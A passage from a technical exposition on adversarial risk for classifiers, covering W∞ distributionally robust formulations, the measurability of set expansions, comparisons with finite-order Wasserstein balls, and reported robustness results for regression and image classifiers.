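To show that the left side is no larger, let μ′ be any distribution in the ball. We can couple X ~ μ and X′ ~ μ′ so that d(X, X′) ≤ ε almost surely. Then X′ is almost surely one of the points in the supremum that defines φ^ε(X), so φ(X′) ≤ φ^ε(X). Taking expectations gives E_μ′[φ] ≤ E_μ[φ^ε(X)] for every μ′ in the ball.

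For the other direction, fix a small δ > 0. For each x, choose a point m(x) within ε of x at which the loss is at least φ^ε(x) − δ. (If φ^ε(x) is infinite, choose a point where the loss exceeds 1/δ.) Suppose the choice depends on x in a measurable way. Then m is an admissible map, the push-forward m#μ lies in the W∞ ball, and when φ^ε is finite

E_{m#μ}[φ] = E_μ[φ(m(X))] ≥ E_μ[φ^ε(X)] − δ.

Letting δ go to 0 proves the identity. Because the near-worst distribution came from a map, we also have R_map ≥ R_sup − δ for every δ. The chain of inequalities then implies that all four risks are equal.

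The only delicate step is choosing the points measurably. We can always choose a near-worst point for each x, but if the choices are arbitrary, the preimage m⁻¹(B) of a Borel set B may have no defined probability, and then m#μ is not a distribution. For a continuous loss on Euclidean space with ε > 0, we can list a countable dense set of points q₁, q₂, … and send x to the first qₖ that is closer to x than ε and has loss above φ^ε(x) − δ. Each condition defines a Borel set of x, so this rule is measurable. Pydi and Jog allow a far larger class of losses, for which they use a selection theorem from Bertsekas and Shreve's book on stochastic control. The same problem arises there when a controller must choose a near-optimal action in every state.

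On finitely many points the choice is trivial, and one can check the identity by hand. Let the inputs be 0, 1, 2 and 3 with their usual distances, and let ε = 1.

| Point x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass before the attack | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Loss φ(x) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Worst loss within reach, φ^ε(x) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Destination of the mass at x | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mass after the attack | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

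The expected loss before the attack is 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.5. The average of φ^ε is 0.4 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 3.4. The expected loss under the new distribution is 0.4·1 + 0.6·5, which is again 3.4.

The identity replaces one search over all distributions in the ball with a separate search near each input. Adversarial training, a standard defence, searches this way. *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning* (Pydi, 2022) describes the method as computing the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation of each training example. If the distribution μ puts equal mass on every training example, an exact version of adversarial training minimises the worst expected loss over a W∞ ball around μ.

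How easy the search is depends on the classifier. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, solve it exactly for linear classifiers with score f(x) = θ·x + b and labels y = ±1. If the ℓₚ norm measures the perturbation, the worst one lowers the margin y·f(x) by

ε·‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For instance, suppose each of 3,072 pixel values has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the adversary can change every pixel value by up to 0.01. Each change alone shifts the score by at most 0.0001, but together they can shift it by about 0.31.

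Neural networks usually have no such formula. In practice, attackers follow the gradient of the loss to a bad point within the budget, which may not be the worst one, so the average loss under these attacks can be lower than R_sup. Khim and Loh instead bound the supremum from above by letting the adversary pick a different perturbation for every path through the network from input to output. A real adversary must use the same perturbation on all paths, so the bound may be well above the supremum, but it is never below it.

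### The worst-case probability of a region

For class 0 under 0-1 loss, φ^ε(x) is 1 exactly when some point of A lies within ε of x, that is, when x belongs to the Minkowski expansion A⊕ε. The identity becomes

the supremum of μ′(A) over all μ′ with W∞(μ, μ′) ≤ ε = μ(A⊕ε).

The set definition of W∞ implies that no μ′ in the ball can give A a probability greater than the μ-probability of A's closed ε-expansion. The identity gives the exact maximum for each region A, though different regions may need different distributions μ′ to reach it. As a function of A, this maximum is a Choquet capacity under conditions given later.

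The adversary chooses the new distributions p₀′ and p₁′ separately, so for both classes together the worst-case error of the region A is

T/(T+1) · p₀(A⊕ε) + 1/(T+1) · p₁((Aᶜ)⊕ε).

In the running example, p₀ = N(−1, 1) and p₁ = N(1, 1) with equal priors, A = [0, ∞) and ε = 0.5. Under attack, a class-0 input is misclassified if it is at least −0.5. This has probability 0.309, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 0.5, and by symmetry class-1 inputs fall below 0.5 equally often. The adversary therefore raises the error from 0.159 to 0.309. The added 0.150 comes from inputs within 0.5 of the threshold that the classifier would otherwise get right.

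Quite different attacks reach this value. The adversary can shift all of class 0 to the right by 0.5, which gives N(−0.5, 1), a distribution with mass 0.309 on [0, ∞). Or it can move only the inputs in [−0.5, 0), sending them all to 0. The resulting distribution is no longer normal, because it has an atom of mass 0.150 at 0. For class 1, the adversary can move the inputs in [0, 0.5) to the left by 0.5. Sending them to 0 would not work, because the classifier still outputs 1 there.

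For other budgets, the error of the same classifier is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1 − ε.

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 0.159 | 0.227 | 0.309 | 0.401 | 0.500 | 0.691 |

At ε = 1, the adversary can move the mean of each class onto the threshold. For larger ε, the classifier is less accurate than random guessing.

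If class 0 is three times as common, the best threshold without an adversary is about 0.55. Its error is 0.127 on clean data and 0.240 against an adversary with a budget of 0.5. The identity applies to a fixed classifier, so whether another threshold would do better under attack is a separate question.

The identity also covers losses with more than two values. Take the score f(x) = x and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which penalises even correct answers if their margin is too small. In the example with equal priors, the clean expectation of this loss is 0.399. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary who moves points lowers every margin by 0.5, which raises the expectation to 0.698. Shifting each class by 0.5 towards the other attains the same value.

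### A region whose expansion has no well-defined probability

The formula μ(A⊕ε) requires the expansion A⊕ε to be measurable, so that it has a probability. This holds for the decision regions of ordinary neural networks. If the network labels an input 1 when a continuous score is positive, the region labeled 1 is open and its complement is closed. In Euclidean space, the Minkowski expansion of an open set is open and that of a closed set is closed, so both expansions are Borel sets. But a theorem that gives a limit no classifier can beat must cover all regions, and measurability of the expansion is then not guaranteed.

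Pydi and Jog construct a Borel set in three-dimensional space whose expansion is not Borel. They start from the known fact that some Borel sets S inside the square [−ε, ε]² have a non-Borel projection onto the horizontal axis. This projection, S₁, consists of all x₁ for which some point (x₁, x₂) belongs to S.

Now bend the square into half a cylinder of radius ε around the first coordinate axis, sending

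(x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂, √(ε² − x₂²)).

The region A is the bent copy of S, and it is still a Borel set. Each point of A is exactly ε from the point of the axis with the same first coordinate, and farther than ε from every other point of the axis. So (t, 0, 0) belongs to A⊕ε exactly when S contains a point with first coordinate t, that is, when t is in S₁. A⊕ε therefore intersects the axis in a copy of S₁, which is not Borel. A Borel set would intersect the axis in a Borel set, so A⊕ε is not Borel. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) cites this example for every dimension above one, although the half-cylinder needs three dimensions.

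Despite this example, A⊕ε still has a well-defined probability whenever A is Borel. The expansion is itself a shadow of the set of pairs (x, x′) with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ ∈ A, which is Borel if A is. Shadows of Borel sets are analytic, meaning that they are continuous images of Borel sets, and every analytic set is universally measurable. For every distribution μ, a universally measurable set lies between two Borel sets with the same μ-probability, and this common value is the only reasonable probability for the set. Pydi and Jog extend each distribution to the universally measurable sets, which form the universal completion of the Borel sets. The adversarial risk then has a definite value for every Borel region A in any complete separable metric space. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) also works with universally measurable sets.

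General losses reduce to this case one level at a time. For any number t, φ^ε(x) exceeds t exactly when some x′ within ε of x has φ(x′) > t. Hence

{φ^ε > t} = {φ > t}⊕ε.

A loss φ is called upper semi-analytic if every set {φ > t} is analytic, and all Borel functions satisfy this. Every set {φ^ε > t} is then analytic too, and φ^ε has an expectation, possibly infinite. The inequality must be strict because the supremum can equal t even when φ is below t at every point over which it is taken.

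*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) still notes that defining these risks requires first arguing that the worst-case loss is measurable.

### Closed and open expansions

A simpler remedy is to use the closed or the open expansion, which always has a probability, but either can give the wrong answer when the data have atoms.

Let μ be the point mass at 0 and ε = 0.5. If A = (0.5, ∞), the adversary cannot reach A because it can move the point at most to 0.5, so the worst-case probability of A is 0. The closed expansion of A is [0, ∞), which contains 0 and so gives 1. If A = [0.5, ∞), the adversary can reach A, so the worst-case probability is 1. The open expansion is (0, ∞), which excludes 0 and so gives 0. Closed expansions can therefore overstate the risk, and open ones can understate it. Any finite training set consists of atoms, but the error occurs only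 if an atom lies at distance exactly ε from the region or its complement.

Pydi mentions the further defect that neither version reduces to the standard risk when ε = 0. The closed expansion then adds the boundary of A, and the open expansion is empty because no distance is less than 0.

In Euclidean space with a positive budget, the difference disappears if the distributions have densities. The closed and open expansions differ only by the points whose distance to A is exactly ε, and Pydi and Jog show that this set has volume zero. If x is in the set and 0 < r ≤ ε, then some a in A is closer to x than ε + r/4. Let y be the point on the segment from x to a at distance r/2 from x. Every point within r/4 of y is closer to a than ε, so it is outside the set. The ball of radius r around x therefore contains a ball of radius r/4 that misses the set. By Lebesgue's density theorem, a set of positive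 volume would nearly fill all sufficiently small balls around some of its points, so this set has volume zero.

The Minkowski expansion lies between the open and the closed one, so it has the same probability as both.

### Lebesgue-measurable regions

The same argument shows that, in Euclidean space, A⊕ε is Lebesgue measurable whenever A is. A set is Lebesgue measurable if it differs from a Borel set only within a Borel set of volume zero. Pydi and Jog conclude that the adversarial risk is well defined for every Lebesgue-measurable region and for any p₀ and p₁, and that it equals the W∞ risk. Pydi repeats both claims, but they are too broad as stated, because a distribution without a density can put all its mass on a set of volume zero.

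Here is a counterexample in the plane. Let p₀ be uniform on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Let N be a subset of [0, 1] that is not Lebesgue measurable, and let A consist of the points (t, ε) with t in N. Since A lies on a line, it has area zero and is Lebesgue measurable. It does not meet the segment, so the clean error on class 0, p₀(A), is 0. The distance from (s, 0) to (t, ε) is √(ε² + (s − t)²), which is at most ε only if s = t. So A⊕ε meets the segment in exactly the points (t, 0) with t in N, and the adversarial error on class 0, p₀(A⊕ε), is undefined.

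Researchers often use distributions of this kind when they model images as points on a surface of much lower dimension than the space of pixel values. But no real classifier would have a region like A. The problem disappears if we assume either that A is Borel or that p₀ and p₁ have densities.

With densities, a Lebesgue-measurable region even has a simple worst-case attack. Choose a countable subset D of A such that every point of A is a limit of points of D. Any input closer to A than ε is also closer than ε to some point of D, so the adversary can move it there. The only points of A⊕ε that this rule may leave out have distance exactly ε from A, and together they have volume zero. The attack therefore places mass μ(A⊕ε) on D and hence on A. (Other distributions in the ball may assign A no probability at all, so the supremum has to run over those that do.)

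The adversarial risk can depend heavily on parts of a region that have probability zero under the clean distribution. Suppose a classifier on the real line answers 1 for rational numbers and 0 for all others. If p₀ is a normal distribution, the classifier's error on class 0 is 0 without an adversary, because the rationals are countable and so have probability zero. With any positive budget, the adversary can move every class-0 input to a rational number, which raises the error on class 0 to 1.

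### When a worst attack exists

The identity equates suprema, and there may be no attack that attains them. For 0-1 loss, some attack always does, because φ takes only the values 0 and 1. If φ^ε(x) = 1, some point within reach of x must have loss exactly 1, and the near-worst choice with δ = ½ is such a point. So for every Borel region A, there is a (universally measurable) map that sends each point of A⊕ε into A and moves no point farther than ε.

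This can fail when the loss takes more than two values. Let φ(x) = x for 0 ≤ x < 1 and 0 elsewhere, let μ be the point mass at 0.5, and let ε = 0.5. The adversary can make the loss as close to 1 as desired by moving the point toward 1, but the loss at 1 is 0.

Upper semicontinuity rules out such drops because it requires φ(x) to be at least as large as any limit of the values φ(xₙ) whenever points xₙ converge to x. An upper semicontinuous function attains its maximum on every compact set, and closed balls in Euclidean space are compact, so each input has a worst point within reach. Pydi and Jog use a second selection theorem to choose these points measurably, which gives a map that attains all four suprema at once.

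They state this result for all complete separable metric spaces, but their proof relies on balls being compact, which is not true in every such space. For a counterexample, take the points 0, 1, 2, … with distance ε between any two different points. Every function on this space is continuous. Let the loss be φ(0) = 0 and φ(n) = 1 − 1/n for n ≥ 1, and let μ be the point mass at 0. Every point is within ε of 0, so the supremum of the loss is 1. But the loss is below 1 at every point, so its average under any distribution is also below 1, and no distribution attains the supremum.

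Only the existence of a worst attack fails here. The four risks are still equal, because maps arbitrarily close to the worst case exist for every upper semi-analytic loss. The equality therefore holds more widely than Pydi and Jog's theorem states, since the theorem covers maps and kernels only when the loss is upper semicontinuous.

The table below combines Pydi and Jog's two tables of results, one for 0-1 loss and one for general losses, and adds the qualifications from the arguments above. "Supremum", "maps", "kernels" and "ball" stand for R_sup, R_map, R_ker and R_ball.

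| Loss | Assumption | Equal according to Pydi and Jog | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | A is Borel | Supremum, maps, ball | Kernels too; some map attains the worst case |
| 0-1 | Euclidean space, A Lebesgue measurable | Supremum, ball | Can fail if p₀ or p₁ has no density |
| 0-1 | Euclidean space, A Lebesgue measurable, p₀ and p₁ have densities | Supremum, maps, ball, closed expansion | Open expansion too; both expansions need ε > 0 |
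| General | φ upper semi-analytic | Supremum, ball | Maps and kernels too |
| General | Euclidean space, φ Lebesgue measurable | Supremum, ball | Can fail without densities |
| General | φ upper semicontinuous | Supremum, maps, kernels, ball | Some map attains the worst case if closed balls are compact |

### How the equivalence emerged

Researchers noticed the link between adversarial training and distributional robustness before anyone proved it carefully. Pydi credits Staib and Jegelka (2017) and Tu and colleagues (2019) with observations similar to the general identity. In a paper that first appeared in 2018, Khim and Loh defined the adversarial risk as an expected supremum over ℓₚ balls and discussed its relation to distributionally robust risk in an appendix.

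Pydi and Jog then proved in a 2019 paper (presented in 2020, journal version 2021) that kernels and W∞ balls give the same risk. Their second paper, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2021, expanded journal version January 2024), established how both relate to maps and to set expansions. By then other researchers were treating the W∞ ball as a standard description of the attacker. For example, *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) introduces it as a useful model of adversarial attacks and builds its dual problems on it.

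## How W∞ balls differ from other sets of distributions

A W∞ ball limits how far each input can move. A ball in a Wasserstein distance of finite order limits only an average of these distances, so an adversary can move a few inputs much farther by leaving most of the others in place. *Infinity-Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2026) attributes the close connection between W∞ balls and adversarial perturbations to the uniform bound on how far inputs move.

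Since Wₚ never exceeds W∞, the Wₚ ball of radius ε contains the W∞ ball of the same radius. As Pydi and Jog note, the Wₚ adversary is therefore at least as strong as the W∞ adversary, for every classifier and every loss. A guarantee against the Wₚ adversary also covers attacks with a fixed budget per input, but it may be far too pessimistic for them.

### The worst-case probability under an average budget

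Let d(x, A) be the distance from x to the region A, and let ε be positive. The largest probability that any distribution within W₁ distance ε of μ can give to A is

the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λε + E_μ[(1 − λ·d(X, A))₊],

where (t)₊ means t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula is a special case of a duality theorem that Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved for a wide class of transport costs and for upper semicontinuous losses, which here means closed regions A.

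We can read λ as a penalty per unit of distance. Suppose the adversary moves x to x′, and its score is 1 if x′ lies in A and 0 otherwise, minus λ·d(x, x′). Reaching A takes a move of at least d(x, A), so the score is at most (1 − λ·d(x, A))₊. Taking expectations over a coupling whose average move is at most ε shows that the new probability of A is at most λε + E_μ[(1 − λ·d(X, A))₊]. This holds for every λ, so we can take the smallest of these bounds.

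The adversary can reach this value. It gains the same reward for every input it moves into A, so it should start with the inputs closest to A and continue outwards until the budget runs out at some distance c. If the distances have no atoms and A is closed, the probability of A is then μ(d(X, A) ≤ c), which is the value of the formula at λ = 1/c. If the budget is large enough to move every input into A, the worst-case probability is 1.

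When the distribution has atoms, the adversary may have to split the last atom it moves. For example, suppose four images of equal weight are at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 3 from the nearest misclassified point, and ε = 0.25. Under W₁, the total distance moved can be at most 4 × 0.25 = 1. Moving the first two images uses 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is enough to move half the weight of the third, so the error is 2.5/4 = 0.625. Under W∞ with the same radius, only the first image can be moved to a misclassified point, so the error is 0.25.

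In the running example, p₀ = N(−1, 1), A = [0, ∞) and ε = 0.5. The W₁ adversary can move every class-0 input between −1.645 and 0 to the threshold. These inputs make up 0.582 of the mass and move 0.86 on average, so the average movement over all class-0 inputs is 0.5, the most that ε allows. Together with the 0.159 already in A, this gives a class-0 error of 0.741, against 0.309 for W∞. The minimum over λ is at λ = 1/1.645, or 0.608. Other values of λ give weaker bounds, such as 0.750 at λ = 0.5 and 0.816 at λ = 1.

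For a general finite p, the same reasoning applies with dᵖ in place of d and εᵖ in place of ε.

| Order p | 1 | 2 | 10 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest input that the adversary moves into A | 1.645 | 1.25 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| Class-0 error | 0.741 | 0.597 | 0.391 | 0.309 |

In every column, the worst-case probability of A is the original probability of an expanded version of A. For W∞ the width of the expansion is always ε. For finite p it depends on μ and on A itself, because a region with little mass nearby leaves the adversary with budget to reach farther. (This is also why the inequality behind Huber and Strassen's theory can fail for W₁ balls.)

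The difference is greatest for rare events. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) finds that the worst-case probability of a rare event over a W₂ ball falls more slowly than exponentially as the event moves further into the tail, even though its probability under the original distribution falls exponentially. For example, a standard normal variable exceeds 5 with probability 0.0000003. With a radius of 0.5, the worst-case probability is 0.0000034 over the W∞ ball, 0.032 over the W₂ ball and 0.146 over the W₁ ball. A W₂ adversary can move the inputs between about 1.85 and 5, which make up about 3% of all inputs, up to 5. A W∞ adversary cannot move any input by more than 0.5.

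Finite orders are technically convenient because the distinction between open and closed expansions no longer matters. For the point mass at 0 with ε = 0.5, both [0.5, ∞) and (0.5, ∞) have worst-case probability 1 under W₁, because moving slightly less than all of the mass allows it to move slightly farther than 0.5 while keeping the average distance within ε.

*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) uses a version of the duality theorem that allows infinite transport costs, which covers W∞. The cost in this case is zero for moves of length up to ε and infinite for longer ones. Multiplying this cost by any λ > 0 leaves it unchanged, so only moves within ε are allowed and the expectation in the dual formula becomes E_μ[φ^ε(X)]. The remaining term vanishes as λ goes to 0, which gives the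 central identity of the previous section.

### When the worst-case loss is infinite

The 0-1 loss never exceeds 1, so a stronger adversary can at most push the error to 1. Unbounded losses are more sensitive to the order. Suppose the adversary moves only a share η of the mass, all of it over a distance M. The budget requires η·Mᵖ ≤ εᵖ, so M can be as large as ε·η^(−1/p). If the loss grows like the square of the distance, this share adds about

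η·M² = ε²·η^(1−2/p)

to the expected loss. For p below 2 the exponent is negative, and the adversary can make the loss arbitrarily large by choosing a small enough η. With p = 1, ε = 0.5 and η = 0.001, for example, one input in a thousand moves 500 units and adds about 250. At p = 2 the added loss stays at 0.25 for every η, and for larger p it goes to zero with η.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, state the general rule that if a loss grows faster than linearly, by any extra power, its worst-case expectation over a W₁ ball is infinite at every positive radius. For convex losses with a bounded slope, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives a finite worst case equal to the clean expectation plus ε times the largest slope. The hinge loss in the running example has largest slope 1, so its worst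 case over the W₁ ball is 0.399 + 0.5 = 0.899. The W∞ adversary reached only 0.698 because it cannot take budget from inputs with a comfortable margin, where small moves have no effect, and spend it on others.

Under W∞, the expected loss stays finite whenever the data are bounded and the loss is bounded on bounded sets, since the moved data are still bounded. If the data are unbounded, the expected loss can become infinite. For example, the loss exp(x²/2)/(1 + x²) on the real line has expectation 1.25 under N(0, 1), but moving each point away from the origin by any ε > 0 multiplies the loss by roughly exp(ε|x|) far from the origin, which makes the expectation infinite. Infinite expected loss is less of a concern for images, because an adversary who must keep pixel values in their permitted range cannot move an image very far, whatever the order of the Wasserstein distance.

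### Linear regression under different orders

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, worked out the squared loss for all orders from 2 to ∞. Their adversary moves the inputs xᵢ but not the outputs yᵢ. For a coefficient vector β, let rᵢ = |xᵢ·β − yᵢ| be the residual of observation i, and let ‖β‖_* be the dual norm of β, the largest change in the prediction that a move of length 1 can cause. The worst-case loss over the Wₚ ball around n observations is

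the supremum of (1/n) Σ (rᵢ + tᵢ‖β‖_*)² over all tᵢ ≥ 0 whose p-th powers average at most εᵖ.

Each observation thus has its own perturbation budget tᵢ, and p determines how freely the adversary can shift budget between observations. At p = ∞ every tᵢ equals ε, which is adversarial training. At p = 2 the supremum has the closed form

(√(mean of rᵢ²) + ε‖β‖_*)².

If the norm on the inputs is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, minimising this expression gives the square-root Lasso, an established regression method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

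For two observations with residuals 0 and 2, with ‖β‖_* = 1 and ε = 1, the clean loss is 2. Under adversarial training, the loss is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5. The W₂ adversary moves only the second observation, by √2, and raises the loss to 5.83.

Stefansson and colleagues proved that the mean squared difference between fitted and true predictions on the sample shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n in general, and as fast as 1/n under further conditions on the inputs. Neither rate depends on the order p. The radius that achieves these rates can be chosen without knowing the noise level, as was already known for the square-root Lasso and for adversarial training.

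In simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞, the errors followed the predicted rates for every p. Each setting had ten runs. The fast-rate simulations used ten independent inputs, uniform on [−1, 1], and noise with standard deviation 0.5. Five of the inputs had a true coefficient of 3, and the rest had a coefficient of 0. The slow-rate simulations used two correlated inputs with coefficients 2 and −1.

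When there are more coefficients than observations, the minimiser fits the data exactly if the radius is small enough. The largest radius at which it does so is the same for all orders p above 2 but usually higher for p = 2. The rates are upper bounds, so the orders could differ more on particular data sets. The rates also assume a radius that shrinks like 1/√n, as one would choose to prevent overfitting, whereas an attacker's budget does not shrink when the defender collects more data.

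### Attacks on image classifiers

For trained image classifiers at a fixed radius, the order makes a large difference. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, attacked networks with p = 1, 2 and ∞, measuring each move by the largest change in any pixel value. The budget for finite p covers all the data together, whereas Pydi and Jog give each class its own. (In the running example this changes nothing, by symmetry, and under W∞ it never does.)

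The first stage of their method collects candidate destinations for each image, using existing attacks or a new search. The new search follows the gradient towards each of several rival labels until the network makes a mistake, then repeatedly halves the last step to find a mistake closer to the original image. The second stage decides how much of each image's mass goes to each candidate. For finite p this is a linear programme, and it has a solution that splits the mass of at most one image. For p = ∞ no splitting is necessary, because each image can go to the worst candidate within ε.

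The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of their searches produced for one ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on each of three data sets.

| Data set | Radius | Clean accuracy | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

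A statement such as "robust at radius 8/255" therefore means little without the order. The true worst-case accuracies may be lower, since the searches can miss nearby mistakes. The low figures for p = 1 and p = 2 show that many images have a mistake somewhat beyond 8/255, which an attacker can reach because only the average change is limited. They don't show that the networks are weak against an attacker who must keep every change below 8/255.

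Existing attacks designed for a fixed budget are less suitable for finite orders. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, gave the lowest accuracy at p = ∞. At p = 2 it reduced accuracy only to 34.96%, while the new search reached 25.19% in about 1/25 of the time. An earlier attack built for W₂ reduced accuracy to 46.71% when it moved each image to a single destination, and to 31.42% when it used more candidates and divided the mass optimally among them. At p = ∞, adding candidates and dividing the mass optimally never changed accuracy by more than 0.06 percentage points.

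Le and colleagues also proved that, for every Wasserstein order from 1 to ∞, ranking classifiers by their worst-case cross-entropy, the loss that most networks minimise in training, can reverse their ranking by worst-case error.

### Penalties in place of budgets

In the dual formula, λ adjusts itself to the radius. One can instead fix λ in advance and drop the radius. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi proposed this in 2018 as a method for training neural networks. In the version that Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, describe, the adversary may choose any distribution μ′ but pays λ·W₂(μ, μ′)². The penalised risk is

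E_μ[max over x′ of φ(x′) − λ‖x′ − X‖²],

so the search again separates into one problem per input.

For 0-1 loss, the adversary moves an input exactly when its distance to A is below 1/√λ, apart from ties, so the attack is the same as for a W∞ ball of radius 1/√λ. With smooth losses, how far the adversary moves an input also depends on how steep the loss is. For φ(x) = x² on the real line and λ > 1, the best destination for an input at x is λx/(λ − 1), so no single perturbation budget corresponds to a given λ. At λ = 2, the adversary moves an input at 1 by 1 and an input at 10 by 10. At λ = 11, it moves them by 0.1 and 1.

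Sinha and colleagues showed that the search is easy if the penalty is large enough. If the gradient of φ changes by at most L per unit of distance and λ exceeds L/2, the function to maximise is strongly concave, so it has one peak and gradient ascent finds it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues object that for neural networks L is hard to compute and probably very large, and that a penalty that large keeps the inputs so close to where they started that the adversary has almost no effect.

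They therefore study smaller penalties, for which the search has many local peaks. An optimal attack must then be cyclically monotone in the ordinary sense, meaning that no reassignment of destinations lowers the sum of squared distances. Running gradient ascent separately on each input can violate this condition. In their example, inputs at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) end at (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00). Exchanging the destinations reduces the sum from 36.6 to 28.0 and leaves the attacked distribution unchanged, so the original attack's penalty was larger than necessary.

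They propose two remedies. One lets every input in a batch switch to another input's destination if that is better, and then continues the ascent from there. The other describes all moves at once by the gradient of a convex function, because such a gradient is always cyclically monotone. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack at a fixed Euclidean budget of 0.5 per image.

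| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12% | 0.20% | not given |
| Adversarial training, fixed budget | 90.05% | 50.26% | 659 |
| Penalty, separate ascent | 90.08% | 48.86% | 1,320 |
| Penalty, shared destinations | 91.39% | 54.47% | 3,612 |
| Penalty, gradient of a convex function | 91.41% | 57.71% | 4,037 |

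Both new methods did better than training against a fixed budget, even though the test adversary belongs to the W∞ model. So the best set to train against need not be the one that describes the attacker. However, the new methods take five to six times as long to train, and the comparison does not include the extra regularisation that the strongest robust training methods use.

Birrell and Shen analyse a compromise between budgets and penalties, in which the adversary can move an input by up to ε without penalty, and the penalty grows with distance beyond that. The adversary can then move the input out of its ball if an especially damaging point lies just outside. They report that such soft limits improved robustness in earlier experiments.

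### What a W∞ ball leaves out

A W∞ ball contains no distribution in which even a tiny share of the inputs has moved far. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) shows exactly what is missing. It considers the distributions that some coupling reaches by moving at most a share ρ of the mass farther than ε, and proves that each of them arises in two steps. First the inputs move within a W∞ ball of radius ε, and then a share of at most ρ goes anywhere at all. In the running example with ρ = 0.01, the second step raises the class-0 error from 0.309 to 0.319. (The second step alone gives a total variation ball, a classical set in robust testing.)

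The class proportions are fixed too. In the running example, where class 0 is three times as common as class 1, an adversary with budget 0.5 raised the error of the threshold at 0.55 from 0.127 to 0.240. If class 1 becomes three times as common as class 0, the error of the same classifier rises to 0.260 without any input moving. The model also excludes wrong labels. Le and colleagues, for example, assign an infinite cost to changing a label.

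A W∞ ball also cannot make one kind of input more frequent if the other kinds are farther away than its radius. For example, a classifier for street scenes may receive more night-time pictures in use than in training, and small moves cannot produce this change in weights. Sets based on likelihood ratios describe such changes, but Birrell and Shen point out that these sets cannot put mass where the original distribution had none, as adversarial perturbations do. The combined sets in their paper allow both reweighting and movement.

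Li and colleagues distinguish corruption of the training data from changes that occur when the classifier is in use, and criticise methods that enlarge one set of distributions to cover both. They use a W₁ ball for changes during use and robust statistics for the corrupted training data. If an adversary has replaced a share η of the training points, their algorithm approximates the robust objective for linear models with an error of order √η, assuming bounded covariance and a convex loss with bounded slope.

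### The sampling-error objection

Many users centre a Wasserstein ball on a sample and choose the radius so that the ball probably contains the true distribution. W∞ is badly suited to this, as the earlier coin-toss example showed, and even more so when the true distribution has a gap. Suppose it spreads half its mass evenly over [0, 1] and half over [10, 11]. Unless exactly half of the sample falls in each interval, some mass must cross the gap, so W∞ between the sample and the true distribution is at least 9. With 1,000 points, an exact split has probability 0.025. This probability goes to 0 as the sample grows, so more data make a small W∞ distance less likely. In contrast, W₁ averages about 0.13 at 1,000 points and continues to shrink as the sample grows.

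The gap causes this problem. If the true distribution is instead uniform on [0, 2] and the sample puts 51% of its mass evenly on the left half and 49% evenly on the right, mass only has to move short distances, and W∞ is 0.02. García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance*, proved that the sample approaches the true distribution in W∞ if the true distribution lives on a bounded, connected region with a reasonably smooth boundary and has a density bounded above and away from zero. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, the distance is at most of order (ln n / n)^(1/d). For 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values, this factor is 0.997, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at that size. Wasserstein distances of finite order have a similar rate, n^(−1/d), which is little better for such data.

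The W∞ ball here describes an attacker who can move an input by up to ε, whatever the sample size. It doesn't have to account for sampling error, so the objection is not serious here. The goal is to estimate the worst-case loss over the ball around the true distribution, and the worst-case loss over the ball around the sample can approach it even though the two centres stay far apart. For a fixed region A, the central identity gives μ(A⊕ε) for the true distribution and the share of sample points in A⊕ε for the sample. This share is an ordinary average, so with 10,000 class-0 inputs it would estimate the running example's value of 0.309 with a standard error of about 0.005.

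Training chooses the classifier using the sample, so a bound must hold for all candidate classifiers at once. Birrell and Shen prove such a bound for a fixed radius and for transport costs that include the hard limit on each move. For losses between 0 and 1 with bounded slope, the lowest worst-case loss on the sample exceeds the lowest worst-case loss under the true distribution by more than 2Dₙ + s with probability at most exp(−2ns²), where n is the sample size. The same bound holds in the other direction. Dₙ measures how flexible the class of classifiers is and goes to 0 as n grows under suitable conditions. With n = 10,000 and s = 0.02, the probability is about 0.0003. For a very flexible class such as large neural networks, Dₙ may be much larger than s, so a classifier can still be robust on its training data and much less robust on new data.

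## Choquet capacities and the worst-case probability of a set

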